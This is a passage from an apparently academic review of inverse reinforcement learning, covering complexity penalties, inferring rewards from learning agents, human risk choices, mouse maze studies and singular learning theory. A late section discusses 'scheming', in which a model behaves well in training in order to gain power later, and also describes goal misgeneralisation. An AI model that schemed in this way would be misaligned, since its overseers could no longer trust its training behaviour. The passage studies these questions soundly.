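In a task with two doors, the method often produced a reward that ignored the order in which the agent had to open them. In the task with two balls, it sometimes produced one that rewarded the agent for picking up and dropping both balls, wherever they landed. Both rewards are simpler than the true ones, and a preference for simplicity would make these mistakes more likely. Sapora and colleagues suggest adding a negative example, such as an agent that opens the doors in the wrong order. This works because the true reward and the simpler one score that behaviour differently.

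### Inferring the planner as well

All three methods assume that the expert is competent. In 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to drop this assumption in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*. They simulated grid-world agents with biases such as short-sightedness, and trained a neural network to act as the planner, so that the observer could learn the biases from data along with the rewards.

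To stop the network from accounting for the whole policy and leaving the reward empty, Shah and colleagues gave the observer extra information. In one version, she knew the true reward for some tasks and could learn the planner from those. In the other, the network started out as a nearly optimal planner. Learning the planner could lead to better rewards than assuming the wrong bias, but the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the lost accuracy outweighed the gain. Both versions depend on a normative assumption, either that someone already knows what the agent wants in some situations or that the agent is close to rational.

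### What a policy update reveals

*Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) introduced the problem of inferring a reward from the behaviour of an agent that is still learning. An expert shows the observer only its final policy, whereas a learner also shows how its policy changes and visits bad states that an expert avoids.

They modelled an agent that repeatedly improves its policy. From its current policy π, it calculates Q(s, a), including the entropy of later choices under π, and moves to a new policy π′ that chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/λ). An observer who knows both policies can solve for the reward:

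R(s, a) = λ log π′(a | s) + γλ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) KL(s′) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

Here KL(s′) is the relative entropy between π and π′ in state s′, and v is any function of the state. When the agent stops improving, π and π′ are the same, KL is zero, and the formula becomes the one Cao and colleagues proved for a finished agent. The observer can therefore infer the reward from two successive policies without waiting for the final one, but still only up to potential shaping.

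The formula is only as good as the assumption about how the agent improves. Take the learner whose true reward is 1 for A and 0 for B and C, and suppose it starts out choosing A 20% of the time, B 60% and C 20%. It adjusts its preferences a little in the direction that most increases its expected reward, which is a gradient step. The step changes the preference for each option by

(learning rate) × (probability of the option) × (its reward − the average reward).

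The average reward is 0.2, so with a learning rate of 1 the preferences change by 0.16 for A, −0.12 for B and −0.04 for C. The new probabilities are 24.5%, 55.5% and 20.0%. An observer who assumes Jacq and colleagues' update with λ = 1 infers from the new policy that B is worth log(55.5/24.5) ≈ 0.82 more than A. An observer who assumes a gradient step divides each preference change by the option's old probability, gets 0.8, −0.2 and −0.2, and correctly infers that A is worth 1 more than B or C. Both observers know the same two policies exactly, and no penalty on the reward would correct the first observer's mistake without contradicting the assumed update.

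### Rewards from gradient steps

Ramponi and colleagues turned the gradient assumption into a general method. Write the reward as a weighted sum of features with unknown weights ω, and let θ_t stand for the learner's policy parameters after t updates. Let G_t be the matrix that records how a small change in each parameter would change the expected discounted total of each feature. A learner with learning rate α_t then follows the rule

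θ_{t+1} = θ_t + α_t G_t ω.

If the observer knows everything except ω, this is an ordinary linear regression. She looks for the weights that make the predicted steps as close as possible to the observed steps Δ_t = θ_{t+1} − θ_t, and the least-squares solution is

ω̂ = (Σ α_t² G_tᵀG_t)⁻¹ (Σ α_t G_tᵀΔ_t).

The solution exists only if the matrix in the left-hand bracket is invertible, meaning that every change in the weights would have changed some step. Shaping changes no exact gradient, so the features must not be able to express it. For matrices that are singular or nearly singular, Ramponi and colleagues offer a version with an L2 penalty, which adds a constant to the diagonal and so guarantees a solution.

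Their grid world shows the effect of such a penalty. It has five areas with reward weights of −3, −1, −5, 7 and 0, and the learner returns to the start whenever it reaches the last area. If the areas cover the whole grid and the process never ends, adding the same number to all five weights changes no gradient. Among the weights that fit, a slight L2 penalty selects those that add up to zero: −2.6, −0.6, −4.6, 7.4 and 0.4. These are close to the true weights only because the experimenters happened to choose weights that average near zero. If they had added 10 to each weight, the learner would have behaved identically and the penalty would have selected the same weights, each of which would have been 9.6 too low.

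The observer must estimate the policies and gradients from samples, which takes a lot of data. In the A/B/C example, A is better than C by 1. Estimating this difference from 1,000 choices before the update and 1,000 after it gives a standard error of about 0.7, which falls to about 0.2 with 10,000 choices each. Observing more updates also helps, but the error bound that Ramponi and colleagues prove includes a term that more updates do not reduce. Noise in the estimated gradients inflates G_tᵀG_t, much as an L2 penalty does, and so pulls the weights towards zero. Since every update adds more of this noise, the pull does not fade as updates accumulate. Collecting more trajectories at each stage reduces it. In Ramponi and colleagues' simulations, the effect was too small to matter.

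When the observer sees only trajectories, Ramponi and colleagues first fit a policy to each batch, then alternate between estimating the learning rates and the reward weights until neither changes. Only the product of a learning rate and the weights affects a step, so the scale of the reward cannot be determined. Negating both the learning rates and the reward would predict the same steps. Ramponi and colleagues exclude this possibility by requiring learning rates to be positive, which amounts to assuming that the learner improves according to its own reward.

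In the grid world, they compared their method with that of Jacq and colleagues on four kinds of learner, over 20 runs. Their method recovered the weights for all four, including Q-learning and two entropy-regularised learners that do not follow the gradient rule. The older method failed on the policy-gradient learner, as the A/B/C example suggests it would, and needed more updates for two of the others.

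Ramponi and colleagues also tested two simulated robots, Hopper and the arm Reacher, which learned with PPO. The observer ignored the first ten updates as too noisy and used the next ten. A new agent trained on the inferred reward learned well in Hopper and more slowly in Reacher, while the reward from the older method failed in Hopper. A third method, T-REX, learns from ranked trajectories. Here the ranking was the order in which the learner produced them. T-REX did reasonably well in Hopper but failed in Reacher.

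A preliminary driving experiment reports the weights themselves. A simulated car had to join a road with priority, and its reward depended on time, jerk (sudden changes in acceleration), slow driving and crashes. The observer watched ten updates from a learner whose policy was not even differentiable. After scaling, the results were:

| | Time | Jerk | Slow driving | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
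| True weights | 0.0017 | 0.0003 | 0.0000 | 0.9980 |
| Inferred weights | 0.0401 | 0.0174 | 0.0000 | 0.9424 |

Ramponi and colleagues call the two sets of weights quite similar, and the inferred weights do penalise crashes far more than anything else. But a crash is as bad as about 590 steps of delay under the true weights and only about 24 under the inferred weights, so a car that maximised the inferred reward could take far greater risks to save time.

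*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* also starts from trajectories and gradient steps, but represents the reward with a neural network instead of weighted features. The observer knows the learning rate and must infer the rest. The main difficulty is that the learner may produce only one trajectory before its policy changes again, so the observer pools B successive trajectories and fits one policy to them.

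A larger bundle contains more data but mixes more policies. If successive policies differ by at most ε in any state, each trajectory has T steps and |Π| is the number of possible policies, the expected squared error of the fitted policy is, with high probability, at most

4γ(B − 1)ε/(1 − γ) + 4 log(|Π|/δ)/(BT) + 2ε²(B − 1)².

With γ = 0.9, T = 100 and log(|Π|/δ) = 20, the corresponding bound without pooling is 0.4. Bundles of ten policies lower it to about 0.11 if ε is 0.0001, but raise it to more than 3 if ε is 0.01, which is useless because the bounded quantity cannot exceed 1. The bundle size therefore limits overfitting, as a penalty would, but it does so by smoothing the path of the policy rather than restricting the reward. The proof also assumes that the policies in a bundle are independent, although a learner's next policy depends on its last one.

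On simple motion-planning problems, the network learned a reward that resembled the true one. The method relies heavily on the assumed form of the learner's update. In the paper's formula, each step depends on the reward in the next state, whereas REINFORCE, the standard version of this algorithm, credits an action with all the rewards that follow. An observer who assumed the wrong version would place rewards at the wrong times. The fitted network may also have a different structure from the learner's, in which case a gradient step in one may not resemble a gradient step in the other.

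### The cost of mistaking a learner for an expert

Giles and Chan measured what happens when the observer is wrong about whether the agent is learning. Their learner starts with a Q-value estimate of zero for each state and action, and chooses actions with Boltzmann probabilities based on its current estimates. They compared it with an agent that already knows the true Q-values.

In one test, Giles and Chan used a small world with four states and three actions. They constructed four shaped rewards that give an agent the same policy once it has finished learning, so an observer who watches only the finished agent cannot tell which reward is true. When the observer watched an agent that was still learning, with β = 5, the posterior probability of the true reward approached 1 within 500 trajectories.

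This seems to contradict the results for Jacq and colleagues' learner and for exact gradient steps, which leave shaping undetermined. The difference comes from the starting estimates. Shaping changes the total reward that follows a state s by −Φ(s), whichever action the agent takes. Once the learner has tried an action, its estimate for that action includes this shift, while its estimates for untried actions are still zero, so the shift affects what it does next. The observer can use this clue only because she knows that the estimates began at zero. A learner without shaping whose estimates began at Φ(s) would have made the same choices, as in Wiewiora's comparison of shaping and starting values.

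In the other main test, Giles and Chan ran 150 simulations on a 5 × 5 grid with a hole and two rewarded squares. Each rewarded square was worth 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, giving 25 possible rewards, and the agent's moves went astray 20%, 40% or 60% of the time. The learner could reveal more about its reward than the expert did when the agent's choices were noisy (β = 2), but the expert revealed more when β = 10.

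An observer who took an expert for a learner ended up assigning the true reward a probability barely above her initial 4% after 181 trajectories, and one who took a learner for an expert did about as badly. Early trajectories caused the most trouble. The learner's behaviour looked more like an expert's as it approached its final policy. This supports the common practice of letting people rehearse a task before recording them. In most cases, an observer who knew that the agent was learning did well even if she had some details of the learning rule wrong.

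Giles and Chan used no complexity penalty and gave all 25 rewards the same prior probability. A prior that favoured simpler rewards might have changed the 4%, but it would not have corrected how the observer interpreted the early mistakes.

### Where the penalties helped

Qu and colleagues report the clearest success for a penalty in these simulations. Their penalty reduced overfitting by keeping the method from adding cubic terms that the data did not support. The shorter horizon and the bundles of trajectories also reduce overfitting, but without penalising the reward. None of the studies shows that a preference for simplicity identifies the true reward among those that predict the same behaviour.

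The negated reward is a good test case because the usual penalties are equal for it and the true reward. Every method needed an assumption beyond the penalty to exclude it.

| Method | What limits overfitting | What excludes the negated reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues | penalty on the class of rewards | no negative weights |
| Xu and colleagues | shorter horizon | the expert is optimal |
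| Sapora and colleagues | the language model's habits | the expert's states count as good |
| Ramponi and colleagues | many trajectories, optional L2 penalty | positive learning rates |
| *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* | bundles of trajectories | a known, positive learning rate |
| Giles and Chan | a list of 25 rewards | the learner favours actions it rates highly |

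Giles and Chan's observer distinguished the four shaped rewards by watching the agent learn, which she could not have done by watching an agent that had finished learning. She could tell them apart because they predicted different choices during learning and she knew how the learner had started. The abstract proofs that low regret alone cannot reveal a reward do not apply to her, since she knew much more than the agent's low regret.

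An experimenter could test directly how well a penalty chooses among tied rewards, but the result would depend on the true rewards she picked. In the A/B/C example, Laplace and Gaussian priors select different rewards even with unlimited data, and each prior would be exactly right if she had given her agent the reward that prior selects. Choi and Kim's Gaussian prior did well partly because they had drawn the true weights from it. Such a success is not evidence about which rewards people or animals have.

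## Data from people and animals, where the true reward is unknown

Researchers can't directly observe what a real person or a mouse wants, so they fit several models to the behaviour and pick the one with the best AIC, BIC, description length or held-out likelihood. They then infer the agent's preferences from that model. The scores compare the models' predictions, but inferring preferences also requires the chosen model to correctly describe why the agent behaves as it does.

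### Choices under risk

Suppose someone values an even chance of 100 francs the same as a certain 40 francs. The cause may lie in her reward: each extra franc may matter less to her than the one before, so that x francs have a utility of about x^0.76. Or it may lie in her planner: she may value every franc equally but treat a probability of 0.5 as if it were 0.4. Her answer fits both explanations, but asking how much she values a 10% chance of 100 francs could separate them. It would be worth about 5 francs to her under the first explanation and, with a common formula for distorted probabilities, about 30 under the second.

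The difference matters to anyone who acts for her. A helper who knows the odds could reasonably pay 45 francs for the gamble if she only misjudges probabilities, but that price would be too high if her utility is curved.

Cueva compared such explanations on data that Bruhin, Fehr-Duda and Epper published in 2010. In Zurich, 179 people stated the certain amount they considered equal in value to each of 50 lotteries, half of which were framed as losses. The largest model has four parameters besides the noise: the curvature of utility for gains, the curvature for losses, the sensitivity of the probability weights, and their elevation, which raises or lowers all the weights. Simpler models leave out some of these, and expected value leaves out all four. Expected utility applies one curve to the person's final wealth. The table groups the ten models and shows how many people each criterion assigned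 to each group. COMP is MDL's complexity term.

| Model | COMP | MDL | BIC | AIC | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 2.83 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Weights: sensitivity only | 5.63 | 86 | 49 | 29 | 26 |
| Weights: sensitivity and elevation | 9.85 | 56 | 70 | 53 | 43 |
| Curved utility, no weights (three models) | 5.93–9.12 | 12 | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| Curved utility and weights, two or three parameters (three models) | 9.06–13.48 | 1 | 3 | 14 | 21 |
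| All four parameters | 17.13 | 15 | 44 | 76 | 78 |

MDL can give different penalties to models that AIC and BIC penalise equally. It penalises two weighting parameters by 9.85 and two curvature parameters by 9.12, because in this experiment elevation lets a model fit more patterns of answers than a separate curve for losses does. But most of the disagreement in the table comes from the overall size of the penalties. To score better than the model with sensitivity only, the four-parameter model must make a person's answers about 20 times more probable under AIC, 350 times under BIC and 100,000 times under MDL.

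Under all four criteria, most people distort probabilities, with between 158 and 172 of the 179 assigned to a model with weights. The results for utility depend much more on the criterion. The number of people with curved utility is 28 under MDL, 56 under BIC, 96 under AIC and 106 under cross-validation. From the same answers, at least 78 people therefore have straight utility under MDL but curved utility under cross-validation.

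When the straight-utility model wins, it may therefore be only because the person gave too few answers to justify another parameter. It would be safer to report the range of curvatures that fit her answers reasonably well, and to ask her about more lotteries for which the leading models predict different choices.

MDL's answer also depends on a choice about noise. If a model's noise level could be arbitrarily small, its complexity would be infinite, so Cueva sets a minimum. He derives it from the answer sheets, which divided each lottery's payoff range into 20 steps. With ten steps, the minimum would double, and the four-parameter model would need to make the answers only about 12,000 times more probable instead of 100,000. Tying the minimum to the answer sheets is sensible, but it means that the coarseness of a questionnaire, which has nothing to do with a person's tastes, can change which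 preferences MDL attributes to her.

Held-out likelihood can also favour the wrong model. In one of Cueva's simulations, the lotteries' payoffs varied little and the simulated people had curved utility. Cross-validation chose the correct model over probability weighting in only 56% of cases, compared with 99% for MDL. The narrow range of payoffs made the curvature hard to estimate, so the true model gave unstable predictions and the wrong one often did better. MDL, however, sometimes chose too simple a model when the answers were very noisy.

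Sometimes the disagreement between criteria hardly matters. In another data set, 67 people valued payments delayed by three months to four years. MDL selected hyperbolic discounting, while the other criteria selected a more flexible formula with the same number of parameters. The two fitted curves are almost identical, so an observer would draw much the same conclusion from either. The choice matters most when the candidate models attribute the behaviour to different causes.

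The best model in a comparison can also be a poor description of the data. Cueva compared five models of social preferences on the choices of 96 people in a prisoner's dilemma, where each person planned what to do as first mover and in reply to the other player. When the models included random errors, the best was one in which people give weight to what would happen if everyone acted as they do. It compressed the choices by about 11% compared with a code that treats all eight possible plans as equally likely. The models of selfishness, altruism and dislike of inequality all did worse than that uniform code, yet one of them would have ranked first if Cueva had tested only those three.

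### Rewards that drift

Animal studies have the added difficulty that an animal's reward may change while the researcher watches. For example, a thirsty mouse wants water only until it has drunk. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that changing rewards make IRL even more ambiguous, because new ambiguity can arise at every time step. It proposes either a prior that favours few changes or rewards built from a small set of shared features. Research on mice uses versions of both ideas.

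Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, write the reward of state s at time t as

r_t(s) = Σ_k α_k,t u_k(s),

where each u_k is a fixed "goal map" that gives a reward to every place, and α_k,t is the weight of that map at time t. An L2 penalty keeps the maps small. A random-walk prior limits how fast the weights change, by adding

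(α_k,t − α_k,t−1)²/(2σ²)

to the misfit at each step. In one of their simulations σ² was 1/128, so a sudden change of 1 would cost 64, while ten steps of 0.1 would cost only 6.4 in total. The prior thus favours gradual change. They chose σ, the number of maps and the other settings by held-out likelihood.

Their data came from an experiment by Rosenberg and colleagues (2021), in which mice explored a maze with 127 nodes in the dark for seven hours. Ten mice were short of water and could drink from a port at one end of the maze. Another ten had enough water and no access to a port. Ashwood and colleagues selected about 200 similar trajectories from each group and held out a fifth of them. For the thirsty mice, the held-out likelihood levelled off at two maps, one rewarding the water port and the other the entrance. The water port had the higher reward at first, but the entrance overtook it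 after about six seconds. Two maps were also best for the other group, and one of them rewarded leaving the entrance and exploring.

Rewards that changed over time predicted held-out trajectories much better than fixed rewards did. Ashwood and colleagues appear to have used the same held-out trajectories to choose the settings and to compare the methods, which favours the method with more settings to choose. They also selected trajectories with a similar time course, so their results describe a common kind of visit rather than the whole night.

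### Rewards that switch

*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) instead models the mouse as switching among a fixed number of "intentions", each with its own reward. The probability of the next intention depends only on the current one. The method learns these probabilities from the data, so it has no fixed penalty on switching. However, if the mouse usually keeps the same intention, frequent switches make a trajectory less probable. BIC penalises the number of intentions.

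On the same maze trajectories, BIC was lowest with two intentions for each group of mice. Zhu and colleagues call them "thirsty" and "tired" for the mice that were short of water, and "exploring" and "tired" for the others. Their method predicted held-out behaviour better than Ashwood and colleagues' method did, and they conclude that intentions probably change in steps rather than smoothly. The comparison supports this only in part, because the two methods also infer rewards differently. In a simulated grid world, Zhu and colleagues' method did better even when both methods used a single fixed reward.

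BIC is only a rough guide here, because hidden intentions and potential shaping both make the model singular. Counting the redundant reward parameters would make BIC's penalty for adding intentions too large.

Zhu and colleagues also studied nine mice that chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water. Once a mouse was choosing well, the water moved to the other spout. Models with several intentions predicted held-out choices much better than a model with one. Models with two and three intentions had about equally good BIC scores, and Zhu and colleagues chose three because they were easier to interpret biologically. They argue that researchers should decide how finely to divide intentions. That is reasonable for describing behaviour, but then the choice of three doesn't show that the mice had three intentions.

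Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, let the probability of switching between rewards depend on where the mouse is, and let the reward depend on where it has just been. Their method, SWIRL, has no explicit penalty on the number of rewards or the length of the history. They use held-out likelihood to limit both.

They applied it to the thirsty mice, using 238 trajectories of 500 steps instead of the short, similar visits of the earlier studies. They compared models with two to five hidden modes, and three modes fitted best, with high rewards for water, for the entrance and for exploring. The version with both kinds of dependence on history predicted held-out trajectories better than versions with one or neither. In the exploring mode, the inferred reward for a mouse already at the water port was 1.0 for leaving and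 0.4 for staying, which makes sense because the port gave water at most once every 90 seconds.

The held-out likelihood rose further when the reward depended on the last three or four places instead of two. Ke and colleagues kept two because the longer histories divided the trajectories into nearly the same modes. Like the choice of three intentions, this was a judgement about interpretation. Choosing by held-out likelihood alone would have led to a more complicated reward.

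Their other data set recorded mice in an empty arena as sequences of nine kinds of movement, such as sniffing and grooming. All versions of SWIRL predicted held-out sequences better than models that learn the probability of each next movement without any reward. This is weak evidence that the mice were pursuing rewards, though Ke and colleagues take it as evidence for the value of learning rewards. Cao and colleagues' formula shows that if each pair of successive movements can have its own reward, any table of next-movement probabilities is the policy of some reward. A model with rewards and one without can therefore represent the same behaviour if they have the same rules for switching modes, so the better score may come from how the methods fit the data.

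### Dopamine as an outside check

The arena recordings also include dopamine levels in the striatum, a brain region involved in choosing actions. Across the five modes in Ke and colleagues' best model, the correlation between dopamine and the inferred reward ranged from 0.04 to 0.48. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used the same recordings and found a correlation of around 0.3 between average inferred reward and average dopamine level.

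These correlations are modest, but they come from outside the behaviour, which no complexity penalty does. If dopamine rises with reward, a positive correlation counts against the negated reward. It is much less help with potential shaping. On the standard account, dopamine signals a prediction error,

r + γV(s′) − V(s),

the reward plus the change in expected future reward. This is exactly the true reward shaped with the potential V. Even a perfect correlation might therefore lead an observer to the shaped reward instead of the original.

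### A new reward or new knowledge?

All three methods attribute changes in behaviour to changes in reward, but the mouse may have wanted the same things throughout and learned how to get them. In the task with two spouts, suppose a mouse values water at 1 and the left spout has just run dry. If the mouse halves its estimate of the left spout's value after every failure, the estimate falls from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25. A Boltzmann-rational mouse with these estimates makes the same choices as a fully informed one whose reward for choosing the left spout falls through the same values.

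A model with changing rewards can reproduce the behaviour of any such learner by letting the reward follow the learner's estimates, but early ignorance is then mistaken for a temporary preference, rather than for the lasting one inferred with a single fixed reward. Penalising fast changes would not expose this mistake, because estimates can change slowly too. Penalising the number of rewards would not expose it either, since BIC would readily assign a second intention to the learner that tried B and C before settling on A.

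Ashwood and colleagues reduced this risk unintentionally. They kept only similar trajectories, which removed about the first 25 from each mouse, and they welcomed this because they were not studying learning. Zhu and colleagues used the same selection. In the remaining trajectories, the mice go for water first and the entrance later, visit after visit. Learning the layout is a poor explanation of this cycle, because a mouse that had learned the maze would not forget it each time it went home. Thirst that returns between visits is a better explanation.

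However, a mouse that has just drunk knows that the port will stay dry for a while. Its rewards for water and for home could be fixed, and it could leave because waiting at the port is pointless. In a model without memory, this would look like a falling reward for water. SWIRL accounts for some of this memory by letting the reward depend on the previous location, but that makes it hard to separate what the mouse knows from what it wants.

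Ke and colleagues assume that the mice acted optimally, because they had learned the best route to the water within the first hour. That gives little reason to assume optimality during that hour. The assumption is also hard to reconcile with their explanation that longer histories predict better because a mouse may not know the whole maze and so relies on where it has been. If that explanation is right, part of the inferred reward reflects the mouse's incomplete knowledge of the maze.

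Comparing the two groups of mice does not settle the matter either. The mice with enough water had no port, and they showed no special interest in the place where it would have been. This may be because they did not want water or because they knew there was none to find.

The task with two spouts is better suited to the question, because the experimenters decided when the water moved and recorded the result of every choice. The "exploration" intention appears mainly just after the water has moved and lasts only a few trials. This is when a mouse that always wants water should be making mistakes and testing the other spout. Exploration is also more likely after blocks that the mouse ended in the "exploitation" intention, staying after a success and switching after a failure. Growing knowledge explains this timing well. It less easily explains why a mouse in the exploration intention tends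 to change spouts even after a success. A mouse that wanted only water would do this only if it misunderstood the task or expected to learn something useful.

For comparison, Zhu and colleagues included a form of Q-learning in which estimates fade with time. A learning model is the right kind of comparison, but a higher held-out likelihood for a model with several intentions would show only that it predicts better than this particular learner. A learner with a different learning rule, or one that assigns value to information, might predict better than either.

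A more decisive experiment would change what the mouse wants without giving it new information. The experimenter could let a trained mouse drink its fill before it enters the maze. If it then ignores the port from the start, before it could learn anything, its desire for water must have changed. The opposite test keeps the mouse equally thirsty and moves the water. If the mouse changes its route only after finding the new port, the change reflects knowledge. The maze experiment could include both tests by using four groups, thirsty or not and with or without a port, instead of the two it had.

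The discarded early trajectories would also help. In the talk abstract *New methods for tracking and control of dynamic animal behavior*, Pillow criticises standard analyses of training data for treating behaviour as fixed or tracking only coarse measures such as accuracy. A researcher could fit two models to the whole night, one of a mouse that learns and has a fixed reward and one of an informed mouse whose rewards change, then test both on mice left out of the fitting. Learning better explains a change in behaviour that occurs when a mouse discovers something and lasts until the next night, while a changing reward better explains one that follows drinking and reverses as thirst returns.

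## Trained networks: theory and audits of language models

Developers usually know the reward they trained a neural network on, whereas nobody knows a mouse's reward. This should make the network easier to audit, but the network may have learned to pursue something else that earned the same reward during training. To guess what it pursues, an observer needs to know which policies training tends to produce. A preference for simple rewards helps only if training tends to produce policies that pursue simple rewards.

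### A penalty that varies within one network

BIC can't explain why a network learns one policy and not another, because the parameter count is the same for every policy the network can represent. In Watanabe's singular learning theory, the learning coefficient λ, which takes the place of half the parameter count, has a local version that differs from one setting of the parameters to another. It gives each small region of settings a score of about

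n × (loss at the best setting in the region) + λ log n,

and a Bayesian learner gives more probability to regions with lower scores.

The coefficient λ describes how quickly the range of good parameter settings shrinks as the allowed loss gets smaller. If the loss near the best value of a single parameter w is w², the settings with a loss below ε have a width proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2, as in BIC. If the loss is w⁴, the width is proportional to ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. Many combinations of changes to a network's parameters leave its output the same, so λ can be far below half the parameter count. Researchers estimate λ with the kind of averaging that WBIC uses, restricted to settings near the one of interest.

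### Learning in stages

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended this theory from prediction to reinforcement learning. Their loss is the policy's regret. Unlike misfit, regret does not come from a probability, so they assume a learner that gives each setting w of the parameters a weight of

prior(w) × exp(−n × estimated regret of w)

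after n episodes. Some episodes may come from earlier versions of the policy. The estimate corrects for this by multiplying each episode's regret by the ratio of its probability under w to its probability under the version that produced it.

They prove that the score above still holds when regret replaces misfit. The proof requires that no episode's total reward can exceed the best expected total reward from its starting state. This is true if the environment is deterministic and the network can represent an optimal policy, but a lucky episode in a random environment can violate it. At a local minimum that is not global, the theorem needs a further condition, which one has to check case by case.

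Suppose one policy's regret is higher than another's by δG, but its learning coefficient is lower by δλ. The learner prefers this simpler policy until n/log n reaches δλ/δG, then switches to the other. Elliott and colleagues predicted that ordinary training would also move in jumps from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret.

They tested this on an 11 × 11 grid where a mouse earns 1 for reaching a piece of cheese, discounted by γ for each step it takes. The cheese appears at a random place with probability α and in the top-left corner otherwise. They trained convolutional networks with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm. With α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, training typically went through three long stages. They estimated λ for these stages in 25 networks.

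| Stage | What the mouse does | Average λ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-toss | moves up or left with equal probability, wherever it is | 28 | 6 |
| Corner | heads for the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| Cheese | takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

The network has about 197,000 parameters, so BIC would use a coefficient of about 99,000, some 300 times the estimate for the cheese stage.

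These results support the predicted order of the stages, but not the timing given by the formula. Suppose the corner policy earns 0.1 more per episode than the coin-toss policy. With δλ = 98, the formula predicts a switch after about 8,900 episodes. But a single training step used 9,600 grids in parallel, and the networks needed about 1,000 steps to reach the corner stage. The formula also depends on the units of reward. If the cheese were worth 10 instead of 1, the predicted switch would come after 630 episodes, although Adam, the optimiser used in training, largely compensates for the scale of the reward. Elliott and colleagues leave open how their idealised learner relates to gradient training.

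It is also unclear whether the coin-toss stage is a local minimum. On the top row, half of the mouse's moves run into the wall, so it would do better by moving left slightly more often. The plateau may come from slow progress along a nearly flat slope rather than from a bias toward low λ.

### A simple policy may be an unfinished one

The training reward was for cheese throughout, and with more training after the corner stage, the same network goes to the cheese wherever it is. But an observer who saw only the corner stage would probably infer that the mouse values the corner. The policy is stable for a long time at that stage, so watching more episodes would make her more confident. A complexity penalty would also favour her inference, because a reward for one cell is about as simple as a reward can be.

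An auditor with access to the training environment can check for this by measuring the network's regret there. The corner policy misses much of the cheese, so its regret is well above zero and further training will probably change it. Its simplicity is therefore a poor guide to what the finished network will do. It is debatable whether the network "wanted" the corner at that stage or wanted cheese and couldn't find it, for the same reasons as with other agents observed while learning. Further training doesn't settle that question, because it changes the network.

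The experiment shows that the simplicity of a network, of its policy and of its training reward need not match. The network's λ depends on its parameters. In the second half of the cheese stage, the estimates of λ gradually fell while the policy hardly changed, so two networks with the same policy can differ in λ. The policy's description length is very short for "up or left, with equal probability" and longer for a rule that finds the cheese. The training reward took the same few words to describe in all three stages. The theory predicts a preference for networks with low λ but includes no prior over rewards, so an observer who wants one has to add an assumption about how rewards relate to networks.

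### Two goals that agree throughout training

The difference matters most when the cheese is always in the corner (α = 0). "Reach the cheese" and "reach the top-left cell" then lead to the same actions in every training situation. Elliott and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which networks trained this way went to the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation. More training would not correct it, because the regret is already as low as it can be.

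An observer who sees only training situations could rely on a prior to choose between the two goals, but none of these priors matches what the networks learned. The two goals take about the same number of words in English. If the observer's reward model has one feature for being at the cheese and one for being in the corner, the L1 norm is the same for both goals, and an L2 penalty divides the reward equally between them. If the observer's description language has a word for cheese but no coordinates, the prior favours the cheese.

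A plausible reason that training favours the corner is that a network heading there needs little more than the positions of the walls, whereas one heading for the cheese has to locate both the cheese and the mouse. The estimates of 126 and 329 fit this explanation, but they come from training with α = 0.6. They don't apply at α = 0, where both policies have zero regret and the landscape around them is different.

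A better prior would come from experience with similar networks. If a researcher trained 20 networks with the cheese in the corner, then moved the cheese and saw 19 of them go to the corner, she could reasonably assign the corner a probability of about 95% for the next network of this type. Those results would not justify the same estimate for a different architecture or training method.

The same gap appears in a dispute about "scheming", where a model behaves well in training in order to gain power later. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers the argument that training might favour schemers because they can have simpler goals. Many different ambitious goals would give a model a reason to perform well in training, so training could find a very simple one, whereas an honestly aligned model needs one particular goal. Carlsmith is cautious about this argument because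 the difference in simplicity may be tiny if the model already has the relevant concepts and only has to point to one, and because scheming takes extra reasoning, which training may penalise.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that counting possible goals is a bad way to predict the result of training. They argue that, by the same reasoning, networks should nearly always overfit, because far more functions fit the training data and fail elsewhere than fit it and generalise. They also doubt that a network stores its goal in a separate place, and if it doesn't, a shorter goal need not make the network simpler.

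The results on the grid suggest what evidence would be relevant to this dispute, but they don't settle it. Singular learning theory weighs solutions by the volume of parameters that produce them, so neither the number of goals nor their length in words is the right quantity, which supports Belrose and Pope on this point. But training on the grid did favour a simple solution that its designers could have missed, and when α = 0 it kept that solution, which is the kind of outcome that worries Carlsmith.

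### Recovering a reward from toxic and non-toxic text

Many developers finish training a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They fit a reward model to people's comparisons of replies, then adjust the language model so that its replies score highly. Several research groups have trained small models this way and then tried to recover the reward from them.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, trained two Pythia language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic text. The inferred reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal representation of a text. For each pair of texts, let x be the reward for the non-toxic one minus the reward for the toxic one. The loss is −x if x is positive and −2x if x is negative, so a pair in the wrong order raises the loss twice as much as a pair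 in the right order with the same difference in reward lowers it.

This loss needs a penalty to have a solution. Multiplying all the weights by ten multiplies the loss by ten, so a negative loss can fall without limit. Their general algorithm prevents this by limiting the L2 norm of the weights to 1. If the best weights put every pair in the right order, they point from the average toxic representation to the average non-toxic one. The limit on the norm sets the scale of the reward and makes the direction depend on the units of each feature.

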